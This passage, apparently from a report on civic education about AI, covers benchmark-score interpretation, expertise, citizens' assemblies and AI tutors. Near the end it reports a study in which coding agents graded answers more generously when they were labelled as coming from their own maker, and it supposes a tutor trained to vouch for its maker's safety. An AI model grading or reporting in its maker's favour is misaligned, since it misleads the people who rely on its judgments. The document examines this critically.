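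Counting sources would help her less. The programmer Willison carefully reported both scores on his blog, but he took them from ARC Prize, so his post doesn't make either number more likely to be right. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own launch coverage repeated the 99.9% without explaining the harness. It also reports that the chip company Nvidia built a harness with which a rival model, Claude Opus 5, went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. Nvidia's result is better evidence that the harness matters, because it involves different people and a different model.

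OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who says Astra effectively reached human parity on the test. Kamradt is well placed to know, but OpenAI chose the quotation. In its own post, ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world, and that it is not claiming Astra has general human-level intelligence.

OpenAI has an obvious interest because it sells the model. ARC Prize may also benefit from news coverage of its tests, but it has less reason to favour one company. The citizen would see OpenAI's interest most clearly in the announcement's results table, which puts Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Astra ran with two changed settings, but the footnote does not mention that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. As TNW points out, the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. OpenAI had published the effect of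 those settings on Sol only five weeks earlier, so it should have known that the comparison was unfair. This would count as misleading use of statistics on Anderson's checklist.

The track records are mixed. According to TNW, *Fortune* found that OpenAI changed five published figures after the launch, including a rate of made-up answers that went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Not every change favoured Astra, and OpenAI said that evaluations normally vary by a few points. ARC Prize wrongly predicted that AI would keep needing more moves than people, but Astra used fewer than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reported this itself, which is a small point in its favour.

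The citizen can now reasonably conclude that Astra saturates the test when it can keep its reasoning and condense its history. With those features, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, so the test is of little use for comparing the settings. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

She could still misread the 62.7% as meaning that Astra failed more than a third of the games. The score depends on how efficiently a player solves the games compared with a human baseline. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, even though people can solve all of them. That estimate is for different games, so she shouldn't compare it directly with 62.7%. To understand the percentage, she had to learn something about the test, which she could not have done by judging the character of the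 people who reported the score.

### When experts are few, paid or divided

If only a few people have the access needed to measure something, their agreement is weak evidence. Several newspapers reported Astra's score, but it came mainly from one foundation. Anderson's ladder also works badly for a small field in which the leading researchers may work for the companies under scrutiny. Her preference for peer review would count against both OpenAI and ARC Prize, which published these results on their own websites. A model might be out of date before a journal finished reviewing its results. Pupils would do better to ask whether outsiders can repeat the test. Outsiders can partly repeat ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize publishes its testing software and some of the games.

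When the industry pays most of the experts, a citizen who distrusted all of them would have few people left to ask. She could give special attention to what they say against their own interests. For example, OpenAI admits that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. But a company chooses which faults to admit, and a small admission may make its other claims more believable. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares. If every laboratory and testing organisation gets more funding when AI seems powerful, their agreement doesn't remove the bias.

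Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until experts reach a consensus, and Hardwig says much the same. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* also casts doubt on whether novices can reliably reach a better justified judgment when experts disagree. Suspending judgment does no harm if the question is whether quarks are fundamental particles. But if the question is whether a model already in use is dangerous, the model stays in use while everyone waits. Although citizens can't settle the scientific dispute, they can say how much delay they would accept to find out more.

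### Learning to talk with specialists

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think some outsiders can do more than judge experts from a distance. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) and *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they distinguish two kinds of specialist knowledge. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work. Interactional expertise is enough fluency in the field's language to question its members, without the ability to do the work. A good specialist journalist or the manager of a large scientific project may have it.

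Reading alone is not enough to learn how to judge experts. Someone who reads only published papers may come across a claim to have detected gravitational waves without knowing that physicists stopped taking its author seriously years ago. According to Collins and Evans, people learn such things by talking with specialists for a long time. They go to conferences, ask questions, get corrected and ask better questions. They can tell they are making progress when the specialists stop simplifying their explanations.

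Collins and Evans tested this idea with the imitation game, which Alan Turing had earlier adapted into a test for computers. A judge sends written questions to two hidden people, one of whom has an ability or experience that the other only pretends to have. The first experiments used colour blindness and perfect pitch. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colours, so they should be able to pass as people who see them. Judges did find it hard to pick them out. People without perfect pitch have rarely spent much time among those who have it, and judges usually caught them.

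Collins then took the test himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, but he could not do their work. A physicist set seven technical questions for Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist to answer. One question was whether a laser detector could measure a wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying round. Nine physicists in the field compared the two sets of answers. Seven could not tell which came from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. In a harder, eight-question test that he published in 2016, his marks compared well with those of gravitational-wave physicists and were clearly better than those of other physicists and sociologists.

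This is good evidence that interactional expertise exists, but it comes from one man with more than thirty years of practice, and few citizens will get that much practice with AI engineers. The result also supports Goldman's warning about polished speakers, since Collins convinced two physicists that he was the one who could do the work. For public oversight, it may be enough if a few people in trade unions, newspapers and tenants' groups become fluent, provided that others can tell whether these people are fluent.

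### Sheep farmers and AIDS activists

Lay expertise is relevant knowledge that people without formal credentials have gained from experience. The British sociologist Brian Wynne described a well-known example from Cumbria, in the north of England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills there. In June the government stopped farmers in the affected areas from moving or selling their sheep. It expected the ban to last three weeks, because scientists thought the contamination would fall quickly. Their forecast assumed clay soils, which hold on to caesium. The hills had acid, peaty soil, and the grass kept taking caesium up from it.

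The farmers knew their sheep and the land, though not the chemistry of caesium. When an official suggested feeding the sheep straw, they knew that hill sheep would hardly touch it. Scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce the contamination. The farmers warned that penned hill sheep would lose condition and spoil the experiment, and the scientists later abandoned it for much the same reason. Some farmers suspected that part of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where there had been a serious fire in 1957. Officials first blamed Chernobyl for nearly all of it, but later attributed about half to other sources, including that fire and weapons tests. The farmers' knowledge had very little effect at the time because the scientists rarely asked for it.

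American AIDS activists had more success. *Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, describes how members of ACT UP and other groups in the late 1980s studied virology and the design of drug trials until researchers accepted them as partners in the discussion. The activists also knew how patients in the trials behaved. Some patients who feared they were getting a placebo had their pills analysed, shared drugs with others in the trial or secretly took additional medicines. A trial with strict rules could therefore appear rigorous but produce misleading data. The activists argued that researchers should admit a wider range of patients and let them take other necessary medicines, and some statisticians agreed.

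The activists won seats on the committees of the main federal network for AIDS trials, and the government created a way for some patients to get experimental drugs outside the trials. But when regulators approved drugs faster based on laboratory measurements such as blood cell counts, it was harder to know whether the drugs helped people live longer, which later worried some activists. Many of the leading activists were well-educated, middle-class White men, and some grew apart from the movement as they became more expert.

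Collins and Evans dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because they think the farmers were experts without certificates. On their account, the farmers had contributory expertise in hill farming, but neither they nor the scientists had enough interactional expertise to communicate it. The activists learned the technical language and could use what they knew. This probably explains part of their success, but they also held large demonstrations and attracted national press coverage, which the farmers could not easily do. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much fluency contributed.

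### Users who audit algorithms

People who use AI systems can have similar knowledge. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site seemed to favour White faces over Black ones when it cropped photographs for previews. They tested this by posting pairs of faces in different positions. Twitter's own study later found a difference of 4 percentage points in favour of White people and 8 in favour of women, and in 2021 the company began showing standard-sized photographs uncropped. The users could test the software without understanding how it worked, because they could change the photograph and see what happened.

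Researchers have since tried to make such audits more systematic. In 2022 Michelle Lam and colleagues gave 17 people without technical training a tool for examining a system that rates how toxic online comments are. Participants found problems that professional auditors had already reported, as well as some that had received little attention. For example, the system flagged slurs that minority groups had reclaimed for their own use, and missed hateful comments that avoided obvious insults. WeAudit, a tool that Wesley Deng and colleagues presented in 2025, helps users of image generators compare results, discuss them and report problems in a form that developers can act on.

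In a 2025 study by Jaemarie Solyst and colleagues, 17 teenagers noticed problems in image generators and search tools by drawing on their hobbies, identities and knowledge of current trends. A school could easily turn this exercise into a lesson.

User-led audits work best when people can see a system's outputs and try many inputs. An applicant on a housing list, for example, cannot apply many times under different names. Users also tend to look for harms they already know about. Companies can ignore what users find unless the law or bad publicity gives them a reason to respond.

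### Who decides what the question is?

In a 2003 reply to Collins and Evans, Wynne objected that their scheme let them treat the question as settled and ask only who was qualified to help answer it. In Cumbria, the scientists asked how long caesium would stay in the soil. The farmers also wanted to know how their businesses would survive and whether the nuclear industry had been telling them the truth. If the scientists define the problem, the farmers can contribute only what fits that definition. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, argued in the same year that courts, agencies and other institutions help decide who counts as an expert. In her view, the public should take part because it has a right to challenge how experts frame a problem, not because it has technical skills.

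Collins and Evans replied that their scheme covers only the technical part of a decision, and that everyone has an equal right to participate in the political part, which includes deciding what to ask and what to do about the answer. They want to separate the two because otherwise a majority could vote on whether a vaccine is safe. In *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017), they propose a committee of natural and social scientists, called the Owls, to tell the government what experts agree on and how strongly. The government would be free to reject that advice but not to misrepresent it.

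This reply is sound in principle, since a vote can't change what a vaccine does. In practice, technical questions are harder to separate from political ones. The more informative of Astra's two scores depends on what someone wants to know. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, and the Provider Adapter is better for learning what Astra can do with the features OpenAI built for it. A housing applicant might instead want to know whether the model would detect that her form leaves out her disability, which she couldn't learn from either score.

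Pupils can learn, without technical training, to ask what else a developer could have measured. Getting specialists to take the question seriously is harder. It may require months of conversation, as it did for the AIDS activists, and people with that much time may not share everyone else's worries.

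## The case for teaching a small random group well

Mini-publics can reach people who would never volunteer to spend months talking with specialists, because organisers draw names at random and can pay those chosen for their time.

### Drawing forty names from seven thousand

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) puts the usual size of such a group at 30 to 200 people. Organisers invite a random sample of the population, hold a lottery among those who accept, and balance the result by traits such as age, sex and education. Members then get a briefing, question experts, deliberate in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations.

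A Swiss example shows how much balancing this can take. In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a federal technical university, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the national statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses. 734 people there filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of them were willing and free to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of the 177, giving better odds to people from groups with too few volunteers.

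| | Answered the questionnaire | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Politically on the right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| From the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

By these figures, a volunteer with a degree had roughly a 17% chance of taking part, and one without a degree had about a 28% chance. The draw overcorrected the surplus of graduates but only partly corrected the shortage of people on the right.

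Organisers can balance an assembly only on traits they have measured. The 177 volunteers were 2.5% of those invited, while *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives 8 to 13% as the typical acceptance rate. The Swiss organisers suspected that the technical subject had put off people who felt they knew too little about AI. An assembly with few such people will find it harder to say what they need.

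### Why a juror would do the reading

Suppose a city of 100,000 people asks a jury of 41 to choose between two rules for ranking housing applicants. A juror casts the deciding vote if the other 40 split 20–20. If each of those 40 is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of that is about 1 in 8, while the average presidential voter has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election.

The juror could spend 20 hours studying, at a cost of $400 in her time, and raise her chance of picking the better rule from 60% to 80%. If that rule is worth an average of $100 to each resident, or $10 million in all, her study is worth $10 million × 0.2 ÷ 8, or $250,000. Even if the city follows only one jury recommendation in ten, her study is worth $25,000. She might also persuade other jurors, which the calculation leaves out.

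This is a good answer to rational ignorance, but it assumes that the juror cares about other residents. If the better rule is worth $10,000 to her and she cares about nobody else, 20 hours of study are worth $250 to her, which is less than they cost, so paying jurors matters. The answer also applies only after the draw, because a chance of about 1 in 2,400 of being chosen gives each resident little reason to study beforehand.

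### What the Swiss assembly could judge

On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained the history of AI, how it works, and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of parliament then discussed regulation and data security. After more hearings on the second day, the participants identified eight groups of issues. They cut these to five on the third day, and on the fourth they wrote and approved 20 proposals, editing the wording together on a large screen. The proposals included a federal AI office, an independent audit body, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and courses on the dangers of AI for people of all ages.

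The participants were well placed to decide that people should be able to tell human work from AI output, but less so to judge the mechanism they suggested, a label with a tamper-proof digital signature. Such a signature can show who signed a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but a person can sign an essay that a chatbot wrote. A cryptographer could have explained this in a few minutes if the organisers had invited one and someone had known to ask.

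The organisers' choice of speakers may have affected the proposals too. Salathé's centre hosted the assembly, paid for part of it and supplied its main speaker. The assembly then called for lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as one example. This doesn't prove anyone steered the participants. Universities were already the most trusted organisations in the earlier survey, a separate association ran the discussions, and participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people new to a subject can notice a biased tone much more easily than a missing argument, so their rating is weak evidence that the briefing was complete.

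On average, participants said they viewed AI more favourably afterwards. The final report gives no results from a knowledge test, so it cannot show whether they had learned more or had just come to like the people teaching them.

A control group would help a little, because if only the participants change their minds, the week's news probably isn't the cause. In October 2025 Stanford University ran a deliberation on Colorado's AI law, which covers software that helps decide things like who gets housing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67. Researchers would still need to ask factual questions before and after a deliberation to find out whether participants had learned anything. The American political scientist James Fishkin, who runs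 the Stanford lab, usually asks such questions, and in *When the People Speak* (2009) he reported that participants typically gain knowledge.

### Five hundred people and the companies' questions

In Fishkin's Deliberative Poll, participants fill in the same confidential questionnaire before and after deliberating, and the result is the change in their answers. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they don't have to agree on a text. The groups are also larger, which reduces the margin of error. A random sample of 500 has a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, compared with about 15 for a sample of 40.

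In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in a Deliberative Poll on AI agents, with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere as partners. They read briefing materials, talked in small groups online, and questioned experts in live sessions. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, academics and nonprofit groups checked the materials for balance and accuracy. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to those uses if the agent had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action.

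This is a sensible judgment about who should have the final say. But whether approval would protect anyone is a factual question that the participants could not test, and automation bias could make approval a formality. The forum also met before the agent incidents of summer 2026, so the same people might ask for stronger safeguards today.

According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. A participant who thought companies should not release such agents yet would have had to raise the point herself. Wynne made much the same complaint about the scientists in Cumbria. The Swiss participants had more freedom because they chose their own issues, but they ended up with a broad list that no single official had asked for.

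### Did anyone act on the advice?

Meta's account of the agents forum lists participants' preferences but does not name any product that the company changed as a result. EPFL describes the Swiss proposals as a working basis for academic, institutional and political reflection, which does not commit anyone to acting on them.

An older British example went better. In 2019 two juries of 18 people each spent five days on whether an AI system should be accurate or able to explain its decisions, if it could not be both. They mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but cared at least as much about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. The question was a narrow one about values, and the data protection regulator that asked it needed an answer for guidance it was already writing on explaining AI decisions. The version it published in 2020 with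 the Alan Turing Institute tells organisations to consider the context.

A leader's promise does not guarantee that a citizens' assembly's proposals will become law intact. France's climate convention of 2019 brought together 150 citizens for seven sessions, and President Macron promised to submit their proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or for direct implementation. Ter-Minassian (2025) recounts in *Democratizing AI Governance* that the citizens produced 149 proposals, and that the resulting 2021 law weakened several of the most important ones. Some participants also felt that experts were steering them, especially when the experts' advice conflicted with what the citizens wanted.

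The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) would give a jury more power. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years. They would select three constitutions, which set out how an AI model should behave, from those submitted by developers, researchers and the public. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of the three. The council would first have three months of training, far more than the Swiss assembly's four days. But government and industry experts would compile the training materials, so companies would help teach the people choosing rules for their products.

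California is trying a less binding version. In May 2026 the state invited all residents to describe online how AI affects them. A smaller, representative group is due to deliberate later in the year, according to Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate*. The California Governor's Office (2026) says only that the results will "help inform" its work on AI. Sarabi (2025), in *How AI Can Unlock Public Wisdom and Revitalize Democratic Governance*, warns against "participation-washing", in which officials collect impressive public input and then ignore it. He helps design the California programme, so he has reason to want it to avoid this.

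### Lafont's shortcut

Even if officials always listened, the philosopher Cristina Lafont would object. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that giving a mini-public real power means asking everyone else to defer blindly to its conclusions. In a democracy, people should be able to see the laws they obey as ones they have reason to accept, and teaching 40 people doesn't give everyone else those reasons.

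Lafont disputes the common defence that jurors are like the rest of the public, arguing that this is true only before they deliberate. If the briefing and discussion work, the jurors' opinions change and no longer match those of the people they resemble. Suppose a tenant opposes ranking software, and a jury with a representative mix of ages and incomes votes 25 to 16 in favour of it. She knows that people like her took part, but not whether she would have been among the 25 or the 16. She also cannot vote the jurors out at the next election.

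Lafont would keep mini-publics, but use them to start public debate rather than settle it. She thinks campaigners can use a mini-public's findings to challenge a majority opinion or a government policy, and that a large gap between the jurors' views and everyone else's can be a sign to the public that it has missed something.

Fishkin agrees that deliberation changes people's opinions, which is its purpose. In *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (2018), he defends the result as evidence of what the public would think under good conditions, which officials can weigh alongside everything else. The alternative is often an ordinary poll, and he likes to point out that many Americans once gave pollsters opinions on the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. His defense works well for a jury that only advises, but less well for one like Frazier's council, whose decisions would bind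 companies and government buyers.

Fishkin's other reply is to include everybody. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes Deliberation Day, which he proposed with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman. The whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. That would meet Lafont's objection, but it would no longer be a way of teaching a small group well.

Hélène Landemore, who argues that varied groups can outthink uniform ones, answers Lafont more directly. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she says that millions of people cannot all deliberate together, so some will always decide for others. Voters already defer to politicians, who tend to be richer and more ambitious than the voters themselves. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve, at least if those invited can afford to accept. She also wants assemblies to take proposals from outside and to be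 linked to referendums, so that other people can take part before and after the assemblies meet.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks elections avoid deference, but it doesn't solve the tenant's problem unless the jury publishes its reasons, including those of the 16 who disagreed, and she has a chance to respond. A referendum would give her that chance, but most voters would again have little reason to study the question.

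Landemore has since applied the idea to the whole world in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang. They argue that AI developers and governments would prefer a shared slowdown but fear that their rivals would race ahead, so they need independent checks on one another and a witness they all believe. Landemore and Tang think a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and states, could be that witness. Its members could say how much risk people are willing to accept. But they would still depend on technical evaluators to find out whether a developer had kept its word, and an assembly of 1,000 would leave out more than eight billion people.

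### The price of a jury and the price of a lesson

Mini-publics cost little in total but a lot per person. Waves, a British trial of online deliberation run with two councils, has a budget of €1 million. In the London borough of Camden, more than 1,200 residents answered an opening question about social care, and 41 of them, chosen at random, discussed it in three online sessions, according to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. Spread over those 1,200 people, the whole budget would come to about €830 each, and the 41 did most of the learning.

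For comparison, a country that gave a million pupils eight hours of AI lessons a year in classes of 25 would need 320,000 hours of teaching. At €40 an hour, that would cost €12.8 million a year, or less than €13 per pupil, before any teacher training. The lessons would cost more than twelve times as much as the trial, but they would reach everyone in the age group and could be useful for more than one decision.

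A mini-public can also work quickly once it starts. An assembly on food policy voted on its nine recommendations less than four months after it began, according to an evaluation published by the German parliament, the Bundestag, which had commissioned the assembly. Sarabi describes an even faster project, funded by OpenAI, in which 1,500 Americans took two weeks to write guidelines for how AI should handle sensitive subjects.

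A citizens' assembly can take a long time to start. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported in December 2025 that a parliamentary committee wanted one on AI. The committee's vice chair was still asking for it the following June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Assemblies are also much easier to shut down than schools. The Bundestag has closed the unit that organised its assemblies, Table.Media reports.

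Deliberation Day would cost far more than any of these. Ackerman and Fishkin suggested paying each participant $150, so if 50 million Americans came, the payments alone would total $7.5 billion. The small groups would also need several million moderators. Fishkin's lab has been testing whether software can moderate them.

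## The case for letting AI teach citizens about AI

AI tutors could also give private lessons to everyone whom a citizens' assembly leaves out. These chatbots explain a subject, set exercises and mark them, and several recent trials suggest that they can teach well. But the companies that make them are the same ones citizens are supposed to oversee.

### Seven cents for an hour's lesson

In the summer of 2026, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors, using 2,383 students. Each student took a 27-question test modelled on the maths or verbal part of the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. The students then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching educational videos unrelated to the exam. A second test with new questions measured their progress.

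Students with an AI tutor gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one or two extra correct answers. Human tutors did about half a point better than AI tutors on average. The 90% confidence interval ran from 2.2 points in favour of human tutors to 1.0 point in favour of AI tutors, well within the study's equivalence margin of 4 points either way. For the verbal questions alone, the result was too uncertain to show equivalence.

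The cheapest tutor, Google's Gemma 4 31B, cost about seven cents per session in computing, compared with a reference price of $75 an hour for a human tutor. At that rate, eight hours of private lessons for a million pupils would cost about $540,000. In the earlier example, eight hours in classes of 25 cost €12.8 million. The most expensive model in the trial, GPT-5.5 Pro, cost $21.24 per session, or $170 million for the same private lessons. Neither AI total includes computers or an adult in the room.

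A tutor like this is also patient, so a pupil who is embarrassed to ask a question for the fifth time in class can ask it at home. An AI tutor could probably have told the Swiss assembly what was wrong with its plan for digital signatures, if someone had asked.

AI tutors may also be more current than textbooks. Northcutt and colleagues added new models during a two-month trial. But a new model won't necessarily give accurate information about itself, because most of its training text predates it. It would need recent documents or web access.

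Schoolchildren have done well with AI tutors too. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the maths platform Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, in which human tutors supervised the AI. Pupils helped by the AI solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors.

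Neither trial taught anyone about AI. The trials covered subjects in which the examiners already knew the right answers, and companies with an interest in AI ran both. *StudentBench* measured learning immediately after the lesson, so it doesn't show what students remembered a month later.

### When the tutor goes away

A resident who objects to a housing algorithm at a council meeting has to answer questions on the spot, so it matters what she can do without an AI tutor.

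*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high school pupils. According to PsyPost, it took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classrooms. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot interface to GPT-4, a leading model at the time, and others with a version given instructions meant to protect learning. Grades during practice rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and 127% with the guarded version. After the researchers took the tools away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than pupils who had never had one. The guarded version largely avoided this harm.

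The result came more from pupils using GPT-4 as a "crutch" and asking it for solutions than from the model's weaknesses. GPT-4 is long out of date, but pupils may be even more tempted to do this with a better model, since its solutions are more often right.

A newer experiment gives a milder result. In August 2026, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues had 704 adults in Britain practise fractions and then take a short test without help (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026). People who had practised without AI got 65% of the test right, and people who had practised with an AI assistant got 62%, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The assistant gave a complete answer only when someone explicitly asked for it, and fewer than 40% of the people who had it ever asked. In the Turkish trial, by contrast, most practice conversations with the ordinary chatbot included such a request.

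People who asked for complete answers more often did worse on the test. People who are bad at fractions would probably ask more often and score lower anyway, so this doesn't prove that asking harmed them. The researchers adjusted for how confident people felt, but not for how good they already were at fractions.

The experiment also tested a remedy. After each exercise, some participants read a short message about how much of the work they had handed to the assistant and what that meant for their practice. They asked for fewer complete answers and scored higher on the test than participants who had the assistant without the messages, though the evidence for higher scores is fairly weak because the 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. The group with messages alone scored 67%, about the same as people who had no AI. Offering fewer points for answers obtained with more help made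 people use the assistant less but did not improve their scores.

Differences between the comparison groups help reconcile these results. In *StudentBench*, the students without a tutor watched unrelated videos, while in the Turkish and British experiments, people without AI practised the subject. So AI tutoring beats an hour of unrelated activity, but these experiments don't show that it beats an hour of practice. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no practice-only group. They also cite a 2025 trial by Kestin and colleagues in which a carefully structured AI physics tutor did better than an active-learning class at a university, so a well-designed tutor may do more than replace practice.

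Evidence about longer use is thin. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, searched for evidence of harm and found 584 empirical papers. Only 21 concerned AI, and most of those relied on self-reports. A working paper from June 2026, described in FutureEd's *From the Field*, adds to the worry about lost learning but has not yet been peer reviewed.

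Asking the tutor to write an objection to the council is the closest thing in civic education to asking for the answer. The letter may be better than anything the resident could have written, and the council may act on it. But if a councillor asks why she thinks the ranking is unfair, she may not know. In the British experiment, people with less confidence in their ability asked for complete answers more often. Citizens who feel they know nothing about AI might do the same, and they are the most important people to reach with the lessons.

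### Checking a petrol gauge with itself

Even a tutor that teaches very well has a problem when the subject is its own reliability. This problem is called epistemic circularity, which means relying on a source to establish that the same source is reliable. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) gives the example of someone who believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A second person can check by looking, but that relies on eyesight to test eyesight. A photograph would not remove the problem, since someone has to look at it.

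Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use that source somewhere. He thinks sense perception is probably basic, along with memory and reasoning, but that it is still possible to justify trusting them. If perception is reliable, a person can have justified beliefs about goldfinches without first proving that perception is reliable, and can then use those beliefs as evidence that it is. But he later admitted that a believer in crystal balls could argue the same way, so the argument doesn't help anyone tell good sources from bad ones.

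The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the difficulty with a driver called Roxanne, whose case appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. Roxanne's petrol gauge is accurate, but she has never checked that it is. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then counts this as a time the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. This reasoning, known as bootstrapping, would have given her the same perfect record with a broken gauge.

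Stewart Cohen, another philosopher, argues that this problem affects any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable, because such theories make it too easy to know that the source is reliable. But if we must establish reliability first, we need a second source to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on, so we never gain any knowledge. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

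Citizens can check an AI tutor's reliability without relying on the tutor. William Alston argued that we can't do this for sense perception, because any check would itself depend on the senses. An AI tutor is more like the fuel gauge in Jonathan Vogel's example, which Roxanne, the driver, could check by putting a dipstick in the tank. A pupil can look in a textbook, ask an engineer or read an auditor's report. Her reasoning is circular only if she asks a chatbot questions about AI, has the same chatbot mark its own answers, and treats its perfect score as evidence that it is reliable.

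An AI tutor could still become almost basic in practice if the people who write the textbooks, mark the essays and audit the models all rely on the same AI. Research on learning already uses AI in several roles at once. In the British fractions experiment, one OpenAI model served as the tutor, classified how much help each participant had requested, and wrote the messages about it. This did little harm because anyone can check the answer to a fractions problem. The researchers also tested the classifier on 198 invented conversations, and it agreed with the intended label every time.

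AI grading is riskier for an essay about whether a developer deserves trust, where there is no answer key. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to grade answers that were all written by one model but labelled as coming from different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled as Anthropic's than as OpenAI's. OpenAI's Codex did the opposite on one of two sets of answers. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex.

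### Harmless questions and circular ones

Suppose a pupil asks an AI tutor how companies train a neural network, the kind of software behind most modern AI. The tutor explains that a program makes a prediction, measures the error, and adjusts millions of numbers slightly to reduce it. Learning this from an AI is no worse than learning about printing from a printed book, because many people know the answer independently and the explanation would be just as true if the company that made the tutor were dishonest. With some help, she could train a tiny network herself and watch the error fall.

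Suppose a citizen asks an AI tutor whether the company that made it can be trusted. The tutor may well say yes if the company is honest and careful, but it might also say yes if the company has been careless or has trained it to protect the company's reputation. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Relying on the tutor is harmful when it is her only evidence on a question whose answer affects how much she should believe it.

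Many useful questions fall in between. A pupil might ask how often chatbots make things up, or whether a proposed law on AI testing would slow down medical research. The tutor can define the terms and explain the arguments on both sides, but its maker has an interest in the conclusion, so the pupil should check the important figures elsewhere.

A tutor can also mislead by choosing what to teach. In *StudentBench*, the AI tutors planned the lessons, wrote the practice problems and supplied the answer keys, though the examiners decided what was on the final test. If a tutor did all this for a course on AI, a pupil might never hear about the lawsuits against the tutor's maker, and so have no reason to ask about them, even if everything she learned was true. Amy Gutmann's principle of non-repression is a good reason for teachers to choose the topics themselves.

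### How much is it worth when a tutor says "safe"?

A small calculation shows why a second source can be worth so much more than the tutor. Imagine a pupil who thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is safe. By "safe" she means that it would pass some agreed test that she cannot run herself. She asks a tutor built on the model. The tutor would call the model safe with probability 0.95 if it is safe, and with probability 0.90 if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the model is safe, given the tutor's answer, is

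(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 51%.

She has learned almost nothing, even though the tutor correctly calls a safe model safe 95% of the time. Its answer is informative only to the extent that it would call an unsafe model safe less often. An independent auditor who passes 90% of safe models and only 20% of unsafe ones would raise her belief that the model is safe to 82%.

| Source | Chance it answers "safe" if the model is safe | Chance it answers "safe" if it is not | Her belief after "safe" | Her belief after "not safe" |
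|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own tutor | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| An auditor who avoids upsetting the developer | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| An independent auditor | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

The last column shows that the tutor has some use. If it says the model is unsafe, her belief that the model is safe falls from 50% to 33%, a much larger change than reassurance would produce. A company's admission against its own interests deserves attention for the same reason. The auditor who avoids upsetting the developer is barely better than the tutor, so hiring an outsider isn't enough if the outsider will pass nearly everything.

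Asking the tutor ten times would tell her little or nothing more than asking once, because the answers all come from the same model with the same training. If the answers were independent, ten replies of "safe" would raise her belief to about 63%.

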